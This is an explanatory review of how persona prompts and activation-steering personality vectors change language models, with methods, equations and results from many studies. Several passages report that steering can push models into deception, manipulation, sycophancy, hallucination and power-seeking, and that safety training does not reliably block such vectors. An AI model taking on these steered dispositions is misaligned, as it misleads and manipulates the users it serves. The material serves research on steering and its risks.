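# How personality prompts and personality vectors change language models' decisions and reasoning, and the safety risks

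## What a model's personality is, and how a prompt sets it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of human writing until it can estimate how likely each possible word is to come next in a passage. To write a reply, the program repeatedly picks a word and adds it to the passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose developers have trained them further to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning. A model's personality is the stable pattern in how warm, orderly, anxious or blunt its text tends to be across many unrelated requests. People can change that pattern in two ways without retraining the model. They can describe a character in the prompt, or they can add a personality vector, which is a direction associated with a trait, to the numbers the model computes before it picks each word.

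Either change can have effects that the person making it didn't intend. A carefree persona might only make an assistant's tone more casual, but it might also make the assistant skip a check, take a bad gamble or help with something it should refuse.

A persona prompt is text that tells a model what character, role or traits to adopt. It usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions that a service's operator places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. The model processes these instructions as more text to continue from, but developers train models to give them priority over what a user types. *LMLPA* (2024), which presents a method for assessing personality from a model's language, puts its persona text there to reduce the influence of user instructions. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) points out that persona prompts work on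 commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot access, and that they can change a model's personality without retraining it.

In people, personality means characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. An observer of a model sees only its output, which is why *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) calls a model's personality "synthetic" throughout. The qualifier is worth copying because readers easily slip from "it writes like a worrier" to "it worries". In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed that users of ELIZA, the first chatbot, told it deeply personal secrets, as Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) recounts. Putting "lazy" in a model's prompt makes some continuations more likely than others, but it doesn't make the model want to do something else.

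Some researchers doubt that even the modest use of the term "personality" is justified. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' test answers satisfy six defining characteristics of personality. Most earlier researchers gave models the questionnaire without first checking this.

### The trait schemes

Most of the research uses the Big Five, which describes a personality by five scores. To develop it, psychologists assumed that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them. They collected ratings on many such adjectives and grouped the adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. The definitions below follow *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (Kao and Volkova, 2026), and the marker words come from Serapio-García and colleagues.

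| Trait | What it covers | Low marker | High marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, curiosity, liking for novelty | uninquisitive | curious |
| Conscientiousness | organization, dependability, pursuit of goals | irresponsible | responsible |
| Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, enthusiasm | silent | talkative |
| Agreeableness | compassion, trust, cooperation | uncooperative | cooperative |
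| Neuroticism | emotional instability, negative emotions | easygoing | anxious |

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types instead. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, which contrasted extraversion with introversion, sensation with intuition, and thinking with feeling. Myers and Briggs added judging versus perceiving. Each type's label, such as INTJ, takes one letter from each of the four pairs.

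Most academic psychologists think poorly of the Myers-Briggs scheme. The test splits each scale in two, and many people score near the middle, so a few changed answers can flip a letter. People who retake the test often come out as a different type. It also has no scale for neuroticism. Researchers still use it on language models, and a four-letter prompt may well have an effect even if the scheme is bad psychology, since the internet is full of text about what an INTJ is supposed to be like. The test is less reliable for measuring a model's personality. Wang and colleagues cite one study that typed ChatGPT as ENFJ and another that typed it as ENTJ.

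The Dark Triad consists of three traits linked to exploiting others: Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, found that earlier studies of models contradicted each other on much else but agreed that models tend to score worryingly high on all three. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), this pattern is specific to early models such as GPT-3 and reflects the unfiltered text in their training data. Modern models score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. In *Chatbots with personality?*, a study at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than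 70 human participants did. Recent models therefore start out pleasant, at least by their own description. This affects before-and-after comparisons, because a prompt has much more room to lower agreeableness than to raise it.

### From a trait to a prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues developed the adjective method that much later research uses. A peer-reviewed version of their study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They started with a list of 70 adjectives in opposed pairs that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had shown capture the Big Five in human ratings. They matched the adjectives to the five traits and to 30 narrower facets, such as orderliness and self-discipline within conscientiousness. Where a facet lacked adjectives, a trained psychometrician added more, bringing the list to 104.

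The next step is to choose a level. The method has nine, and each one is a matter of qualifiers. For the pair "disorganized" and "organized", level 1 is "extremely disorganized", level 2 "very disorganized", level 3 plain "disorganized" and level 4 "a bit disorganized". Level 5 is "neither disorganized nor organized". Levels 6 to 9 climb the other side in the same steps, from "a bit organized" to "extremely organized". The author of the prompt applies the same qualifier to several adjectives for the trait and puts the result into a description that the model must match. A prompt for high conscientiousness (level 8) could read:

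> Answer every request in a way that fits this description: I like to remodel homes. I'm very organized, very responsible, very hardworking, very self-disciplined, very practical and very thorough.

Its counterpart for low conscientiousness (level 2) changes only the adjectives:

> Answer every request in a way that fits this description: I like to remodel homes. I'm very disorganized, very irresponsible, very lazy, very undisciplined, very impractical and very negligent.

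The line about remodelling is from a short biography, included so that no result would depend on the wording of a single prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues combined each of their 45 personality profiles (five traits at nine levels) with 50 such biographies, which gave 2,250 prompts per model.

A prompt can also include a few example dialogues in the desired voice, which the model will tend to imitate. These often make the character more vivid, but they also make the result harder to interpret, because the examples' topics, opinions or sentence lengths might have changed the output, rather than the trait itself.

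The adjectives have a similar problem. The low-agreeableness list contains "dishonest" and "immoral", and the low-openness list contains "unintelligent". If a persona built from those words then lies or fails a logic puzzle, the experimenter learns more about how well the model follows instructions than about agreeableness or openness.

The last step is to check whether the prompt worked, usually with a questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO, a public Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements, each with a five-point scale from disagreement to agreement. For each statement, they recorded the possible answer that the model was most likely to continue with, instead of having the model write out an answer. They put each statement in a fresh prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They then compared the nine prompted levels with the resulting trait scores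 using Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values.

In eleven of the twelve models tested this way, the average correlation was at least 0.80. A rank correlation measures how consistently scores follow the order of the prompted levels, so it can be high even when the scores change little. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small model from Meta, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.72, but the median score rose only from 2.97 at the lowest prompted level to 3.50 at the highest. In Google's much larger Flan-PaLM 540B, the median for conscientiousness rose from 1.12 to 5.00, nearly the whole scale.

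Prompts that targeted one trait also changed the others slightly. Scores on those traits mostly stayed near where they had been, and conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most. Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. For the small Flan-PaLM 8B, median agreeableness scores under prompts for extremely low and extremely high agreeableness differed by 1.75 points when the prompts set only that trait, and by 0.64 points when they also set the other four.

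Kao and Volkova tested a cruder method on six newer models, though these are now old too. They told the model in a single line that it had high or low levels of a trait, then gave it a 50-item questionnaire, and repeated this 100 times for each combination. The high prompts mostly worked, but the low ones often didn't. GPT-4o Mini scored 5.00 for conscientiousness, the maximum, when told it was high in the trait, and 1.00, the minimum, when told it was low. Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.58 and 3.36, so it still described itself as more conscientious than not when told it was low in the trait.

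The average scores obscure some failures in the individual answers. When prompted to be low in agreeableness, Gemma 2 had a low average score of 1.33, but in all 100 runs it did not agree that it insults people, which is the disagreeable behavior a user would notice first. When prompted to be low in openness, GPT-4o Mini still described itself as quick to understand things in 98 of 100 runs. The most likely explanation is that developers train assistants to be polite and competent, and a one-line prompt only partly overrides this training, but the study did not test for causes.

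### What a questionnaire can and cannot show

Questionnaire scores that match the prompted personality show that the prompt affected the model's answers, and that the model connects the prompt's adjectives with statements the prompt never mentioned. How much more the scores show depends on whether the test is reliable and valid, as psychologists require of any test. A test is reliable if it measures consistently, so that answers to different items about the same trait agree. It is valid if it measures the trait it claims to measure. Scores on a valid test should correlate with scores on another test of the same trait, correlate less with scores for other traits, and relate to things outside the test as they do in people (agreeable people report less aggression, for example).

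Serapio-García and colleagues ran all of these checks on 18 models. Models without instruction tuning failed badly. Their scores on two Big Five questionnaires had a correlation of about zero, compared with 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. Larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones, and their agreeableness scores were related to their aggression scores in roughly the same way as in humans.

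The variation in those scores came from changing the prompt. Each model answered under 1,250 combinations of biography, instruction and answer format, so the statistics measure how coherently one model plays many different personas. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 244 models with one another. Only 3% of the variance in scores lay between models, and the answers did not reproduce the five-factor structure that gives the Big Five its name. A questionnaire may therefore track how a persona prompt changes one capable model and still be close to useless for judging whether one model is more agreeable than another.

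Another problem is that the questionnaires appear in models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires and found strong contamination for some, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory. It measured, among other things, how well models had memorised the items and how well they could match a target score. Score matching is the bigger problem for checking a persona, because a model that can identify which answers count as conscientious can produce the right score without any other change in its output.

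Models' scores on personality questionnaires also skew toward socially desirable traits. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that when researchers gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models including GPT-4 and Claude 3, the skew grew as they put more items into one prompt. Science News' *Are AI chatbot 'personalities' in the eye of the beholder?* reports that by 20 questions the profile had become less neurotic and more agreeable. Aadesh Salecha, one of the researchers, suspects that the answers shift once it becomes apparent that the questions are a personality test. Asking one item at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, should avoid most of this bias.

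Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) found in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* that personality scores also depend partly on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely words. In a University of Novi Sad study, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent over time, while GPT-4 and Gemini were not, according to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*.

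The language of a personality test also affects a model's scores. In *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement Big Five questionnaire in English and Mandarin, 30 times in each language. Le Chat also took it in French. The chatbots' self-descriptions were stable and favourable throughout, according to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, but Gemini 2.0 Flash came out more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 moved in opposite directions on open-mindedness, so Mandarin did not shift every model's scores the same way. No model fully matched survey data from people in the corresponding country.

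The Chinese team could not separate the effect of language from that of training data, model design or how a model interprets translated statements. Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with a different questionnaire in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*. They found a weak but statistically significant variation across languages and attributed part of it to the language switch itself rather than to translation. When GPT-4o played native English speakers from five countries, the personalities matched national stereotypes, according to *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, an article from the researchers' university, UOC. Anyone comparing a model before and after a persona prompt should therefore keep the language fixed and test in the language that users will write in.

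### Style, choices and reasoning

When a persona moves the score as intended, it may have changed the model's style (its vocabulary and tone), its choices (what it picks when it has to commit to one option), or its reasoning (the steps by which it works out an answer, and whether the answer is right). One of these can change without the others. For example, a gruff assistant and a gentle one can both refuse the same request, and two equally cheerful assistants can give opposite advice about a loan.

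Style is the easiest to test, and the evidence for it is good. Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts from the same 2,250 prompts, then rated the posts with software built to infer personality from text. The average correlation between prompted levels and ratings was 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Flan-PaLM's posts used words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous" when it was prompted for extremely high neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" when prompted for extremely low neuroticism. When it was prompted for extremely low openness, its posts expressed conservative political views. The researchers suspected bias in the training data, but their list of low-openness words includes "socially conservative", so these views may simply have come from the prompt's wording.

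Rating how anxious a model's post sounds, however, doesn't show what the model would do with money or an order to obey. Behavioural tasks test this by making the model choose, for example between accepting and rejecting an offer. The experimenter counts the decisions and ignores the surrounding text. Zakazov and colleagues confirmed that their adjective prompts shifted questionnaire scores, but in two of their four case studies the model's choices moved in the opposite direction to the human trend.

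To test whether a persona harms a model's reasoning, an experimenter needs problems with known answers, which the same model attempts with and without the persona. Counting the model's decisions is not enough, because it can reach the same choice by a worse argument or argue well for a different one. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) did this kind of testing using Big Five prompts with benchmarks of both capability and safety, because researchers knew little about how raising or lowering a trait affects either.

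## Building a personality vector and steering with it

A persona prompt changes the text a model is given, while activation steering leaves that text alone and changes the numbers the model computes to produce each word. This requires reading and overwriting those numbers, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Researchers therefore use models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

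### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion adjustable weights, the list has 4,096 entries. The list then passes through about thirty layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds that update to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

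Activations are the numbers a model computes while it runs, and the residual stream is the running total that its layers add to. To steer the model, a researcher can also add a vector to this total, and the later layers will process it like any other update.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and moving in one direction in that space raises some of the numbers and lowers others. Steering is based on the assumption that some of these directions match concepts people have words for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early program that turned words into lists of numbers. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

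*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that early attempts to steer language models this way, between 2020 and 2022, computed a separate vector for each request. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which reused one vector for every request, calculated from the difference between two contrasting prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery and colleagues developed on Llama 2, averages the difference over many pairs of examples, each with one example that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any single pair.

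Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, extended the approach to 179 personality words. They gave a Llama 3 8B model 1,500 everyday requests with and without a system prompt describing the trait, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's vector. Vectors for related words, such as "introverted" and "solitary", were close together. This may mean that the vectors capture some of the words' meaning, although the system prompts for related words probably used similar wording too.

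### From a trait description to a vector

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the process, so that a researcher needs only a trait's name and a short description. Much later work reuses its pipeline, including Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, who applied it to the Big Five. It goes as follows:

1. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. It also writes forty questions likely to reveal the trait, and a scoring guide.
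2. The model under study answers twenty of the questions under every prompt. This gives 100 combinations of prompt and question that push towards the trait and 100 that push away from it. The other twenty questions are for testing the finished vector.
3. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. When Heyman and Vandeputte used the pipeline's answers as training data, they threw out those that missed their target, such as a supposedly flattering answer that scored below 50, and those that were incoherent.
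4. For each answer, the researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over the answer's tokens.
5. The researcher averages these results within each group and subtracts: v = mean(positive) − mean(negative). This is the personality vector for that layer.
6. The researcher repeats this for other layers and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector v to the residual stream at every token the model writes: h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, h′ is the changed one, and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative α pushes it away. Lambert notes that the same vectors can also help monitor a model or keep a trait from developing during training.

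As a small example, suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. If the activations average (3, 1) over answers that show the trait and (1, 2) over answers that don't, then v = (3 − 1, 1 − 2) = (2, −1). Suppose the activation is h = (2, 2) while the model is writing a new answer. With α = 0.5, steering adds 0.5v = (1, −0.5), so h′ = (3, 1.5).

We can measure how far this moved the activation along the trait direction by calculating its projection before and after. Dividing v by its length, √5, gives a unit vector of about (0.89, −0.45). The projection is the sum of each entry of the activation multiplied by the matching entry of the unit vector. It rises from 0.89 for h to 2.01 for h′, while the average trait-showing answer has a projection of 2.24 and the average opposite answer has 0. Adding half of v therefore moved an in-between activation almost to the average for trait-showing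 answers. A coefficient of 1 would have moved it to 3.13, well past that average. Strong steering pushes activations to values they seldom reach on their own, which is probably much of the reason it ruins text.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups of answers, including differences unrelated to the trait. If the careless answers are also shorter, v will partly be a vector for short answers. The vector also depends on the wording of the prompts that produced it. If the prompts for low agreeableness include the word "dishonest", as the adjective list of Serapio-García and colleagues does, then steering with the resulting vector could increase lying just because the prompts asked for dishonesty. As with the prompts themselves, this increase would not be evidence that low agreeableness leads to lying.

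### How well the original vectors work

Chen and colleagues focused on three traits that developers want to avoid: evil, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing too readily) and hallucination (making things up). Lambert describes how the output changes as the coefficient for evil rises. At 0.5, the model's advice is slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme and harmful content in an eager tone. Sycophancy goes from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, and hallucination from small errors to invented scientific findings.

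Strengthening a trait is of little use if the text becomes incoherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait ratings at a fixed level of coherence. They ran Chen and colleagues' code on three open models, had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and adjusted the coefficient until coherence reached the fixed level. The table gives averages over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

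| Model | Chen et al.'s vector, coherence 80 | Chen et al.'s vector, same coherence as prompting | Trained vectors at every layer, same coherence as prompting | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 28.9 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 30.2 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 34.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

When the steered text had to be as coherent as the prompted text, the original vectors produced trait ratings only a third to a half as high as those from a prompt. A vivid example of a steered "evil" model doesn't show how many of its other answers made sense.

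Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to a prompt affecting some tokens strongly and others barely at all, whereas a steering vector pushes equally on every token. They trained a small formula on the activations that a persona prompt produces, then used it to calculate the steering coefficient for each token from its activation. At a single layer and a coherence of 80, this raised the average trait rating for Llama 3.1 8B from 49.8 to 98.8.

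Ordinary fixed-strength vectors trained to reproduce the prompt's activations, one for every layer, did about as well as prompting (the fourth column). So uneven strength helps a lot at a single layer but makes little difference when every layer is steered. The original method's weakness seems to come from how it builds the vector and from using only one layer, rather than from steering itself.

### How hard to push, and where

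Papers disagree about what happens as the coefficient grows. Feng and colleagues built a vector for each end of each Big Five trait and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the steered answers for that trait from 0 to 100. Here are six of the ten vectors:

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
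| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The ratings rise steadily, except for traits that start near the top of the scale. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) also reports a steady rise. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B with coefficients from 1 to 20, found that trait ratings peaked at low to moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

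These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different ranges of steering strength. Feng and colleagues stopped at a strength of 2. Hoppe and colleagues left out every setting that raised perplexity by more than half (perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and it rises when writing turns strange). Both studies therefore looked mainly at the range where stronger steering makes the personality easier to detect. Bas and Novak went further, to strengths at which a judge can no longer find a personality because the model produces so little coherent text.

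Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because the vectors have different lengths. Allbert and colleagues found a usable range of only 1.3 to 1.4 for their version of the formula, which first removes any of the trait direction already in the activation. The output became garbled above that range and changed little well below it. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, scaled their vectors to length 1 and then applied an overall gain of 8. For a coefficient to be interpretable, a paper needs to report the vector's length, and preferably the typical length of the activations too.

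Most researchers set the limit on steering strength by trial. Bhandari and colleagues used the largest coefficient that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more on a five-point scale. Hoppe and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by up to 50% and scores on standard benchmarks to fall by up to 25%. These limits keep the output coherent, but a model that had lost a fifth of its benchmark score could still meet Hoppe and colleagues' limits, and most people would probably not want medical advice from it.

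Steering also lowers the quality of larger models' text. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered Llama 3.1 70B toward emotions, rather than personality traits, at three strengths. The share of answers showing the intended emotion rose from 39.1% to 91.5%, while one rating of text quality fell from 4.3 to 2.5 and another from 4.1 to 1.6.

Steering away from a trait is often weaker than steering towards it, but the table shows that this depends on the model's starting score. Adding the nervous vector raises the rating by 32.6 points, while subtracting it lowers the rating by only 6.4, because the unsteered model scores 13.0 and has little nervousness to remove. Adding the calmness vector does almost nothing, while subtracting it lowers the rating by 41.3 points. Like prompts, vectors can change the model more when they work against its assistant training than when they reinforce it.

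The self-interested vector barely worked in either direction, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. However, hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the easiest to steer of the 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak tested, and hallucination ratings were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. When they compared the two methods on Llama, steering produced weaker psychopathy than prompting did. Developers can't assume that safety training will block a harmful vector, so they have to test each one.

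The choice of layer also matters. Early layers mostly handle grammar and word identity, and the last ones settle the next token, so researchers usually steer personality in the middle layers. Allbert and colleagues chose layer 18 of Llama 3 8B after trying others. To choose a layer, Hoppe and colleagues took the squared distance between the average projections of the high-trait and low-trait examples at each layer and divided it by the sum of the two groups' variances. A high ratio means that the layer separates the groups cleanly.

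However, good separation doesn't guarantee good steering. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045, effectively zero, between the distance separating the groups and steering success. They used one layer throughout, so separation could still help identify the best layer for a given trait. Ten examples were enough to find a direction, but vectors built from a hundred or more degraded less at high coefficients.

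Bhandari and colleagues let the layer vary with the prompt. They gave 80% of the weight to a layer chosen in advance for the trait and 20% to the layer that responded most to the current prompt. They chose both layers based on how much a small push changed the probabilities of the next token. This measures where the model is sensitive, but not whether the change has anything to do with personality.

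### Combining several vectors

If traits are directions, adding two vectors should give a model both traits. Feng and colleagues tested this by rewriting a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as short scenarios and having another model rate the steered model's responses to them. Steering with the sum of the outgoing and compassionate vectors produced high scores on both traits. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

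Some of these combinations are less impressive than they look. Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.843 between the outgoing and solitary vectors, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions, so subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" is much the same as adding more "outgoing". The more interesting tests combine different traits, whose vectors are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The nervous and careless vectors, for instance, point partly the same way, so steering a model towards nervousness also makes it somewhat careless. Feng and colleagues suspect the overlap arises because text about anxious people often describes them as distracted or clumsy.

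Hoppe and colleagues were much more pessimistic about simply combining vectors. They trained a classifier for each trait to distinguish high examples from low ones, used its weights as the steering vector, and applied the vectors one after another at successive layers. The text became incoherent before the personality changed much. They attribute this to training each classifier only on unsteered activations. Steering at layer 12, for example, makes the activations at layer 16 unlike those the layer 16 classifier was trained on, so its vector may no longer correspond to its trait.

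Sequential Adaptive Steering addresses this by training the vectors in order. The classifier for the second vector learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the first vector has shifted by random amounts. The third learns from activations shifted by either or both of the first two vectors, and so on. Each new vector must therefore separate high from low levels of its trait however the earlier vectors shift the activations. With this method, Llama 3 8B moved towards a target of high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism.

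The remedy is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The model wrote at most 20 tokens per answer, about one sentence, which is a lenient test of coherence. The fine-tuned model used for comparison barely differed from the original, which suggests that its training hadn't worked, so the comparison is little evidence that fine-tuning can't set three traits at once.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Feng and colleagues added vectors at a single layer with small coefficients, while Hoppe and colleagues chained them across layers at strengths chosen for the largest effect. Adding two vectors modestly at one layer seems workable, but adding five strongly across several layers probably isn't without some correction.

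Bhandari and colleagues proposed a different correction. They kept only the few dimensions in which their five trait vectors vary most, because they considered the rest mostly noise. These dimensions held more than 95% of the variation between traits, and they concluded that personality occupies a small shared subspace. But five vectors can't span more than five dimensions, so this result is weak evidence about how the model represents personality, even if the correction helps in practice.

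A single vector can also mix two traits. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that their openness vector contained a good deal of conscientiousness. They kept only the clearest examples of each trait and combined a vector for openness with one for the contrast between openness and conscientiousness, but openness remained the hardest trait to steer. One reason may be that models start out so open that there is little to add. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* offers the same explanation.

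### Sparse autoencoder features

A difference of averages gives one direction but doesn't show which concepts it combines. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction, and many features match something recognisable, such as legal language or computer code. A researcher could build a vector for a trait from labelled features and leave out those unrelated to the trait.

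Courtis and Hu (2026) describe a way to build a personality vector and steer with it in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*. Following the method of Serapio-García and colleagues, they had a version of Llama 8B write 12,000 status updates under prompts with graded trait levels. They averaged the activations for high-trait and low-trait text separately, ran both averages through an existing autoencoder, and selected the features that differed most. To steer the model, they added the features that go with the trait and suppressed those that go against it. They searched for feature weights that would strengthen the trait without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

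Features have performed poorly in broader comparisons. AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts for each model, scores steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and answers the request. Heyman and Vandeputte collected published results for two Gemma 2 models. On the larger model, steering with features scored 0.191, a difference of averages scored 0.322, and prompting scored 1.075. The concepts came from an autoencoder's own features, which should have given feature steering an advantage. They aren't personality traits, so the ranking might differ for traits, but features currently look more useful for inspecting a personality vector than for replacing it.

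### Random-direction controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change its output, so a steered model may do worse on a test for reasons unrelated to the trait. The usual safeguard is a random-direction control, in which the researcher draws a random vector, scales it to the same length as the personality vector, adds it at the same layer with the same coefficient, and repeats the test. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single vector could be unusually harmful or harmless by chance.

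The random-vector control works because a random vector in so many dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any particular trait vector. In 4,096 dimensions, their typical cosine similarity is about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If random vectors lower accuracy by two points and the neuroticism vector lowers it by ten, about eight points need an explanation that involves the vector's direction. If both lower it by ten, the experiment shows that the model is fragile, but not that neuroticism has an effect of its own.

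Handa and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell by 45 percentage points with the agreeableness vector, 43 with conscientiousness and 3 with openness. These differences could simply reflect how strongly each vector disturbed the model, rather than which trait it targeted. The researchers compared each result with the unsteered model, which can't separate these explanations, and the openness vector also had by far the weakest effect on personality. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, and a 45-point fall would probably leave a model this small below that, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

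A random vector can be too weak a control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions where they hardly vary. Changes in those directions may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control uses a vector for an unrelated trait. Another shuffles the labels, so that each group contains both trait-showing and trait-suppressing answers, and then builds a vector from these groups by the same steps. Courtis and Hu used passages of random words as a control, to set a floor for their measure of how closely a text resembles a trait. This control tests the measure but doesn't show how adding an arbitrary vector would affect the model.

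### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Fine-tuning, the third way to change a personality, trains the model further on examples of the trait, which builds the trait into the weights so that no prompt or vector is needed. A prompt takes a minute to write but uses up part of the text the model can process at once. A vector takes some computation to build and almost none to apply, and its strength can change from one request to the next. Fine-tuning takes the most work, and traits trained this way don't combine easily. Hoppe and colleagues point out that covering every high-or-low combination of five traits would take 32 separately trained models.

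Bas and Novak compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviours, using 1,000 test questions for each and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The average trait ratings for Llama 3.1 8B, out of 100, were as follows (the study covered formatting habits as well):

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
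| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector may make text sound like a scientist's, but playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life, and adding the same vector at every token is a poor way to retrieve them. A prompt that names her lets the model retrieve those facts when it needs them.

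The explanation is plausible, and the gap for public figures is large enough to take seriously. The high score for personality traits is harder to trust. When the same paper varied the coefficient, character types and formatting habits peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. The trait ratings also don't measure relevance or coherence, which were both lower with steering than with prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence was 49.3 against about 88. Those averages cover all trials, so they may include coefficients far past the useful range and understate how well steering works with a carefully chosen one.

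Handa and colleagues used all three methods. They prompted the models with example answers, fine-tuned a small set of added weights, and computed vectors from a difference of averages. They tested on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, as well as MMLU. The table shows their published changes for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over the five traits. A change of 0.01 in accuracy is one percentage point, and trait scores run from 0 to 1.

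| Method | Change in trait score | Change in MMLU | Change in GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.69 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.74 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Steering | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.07 |

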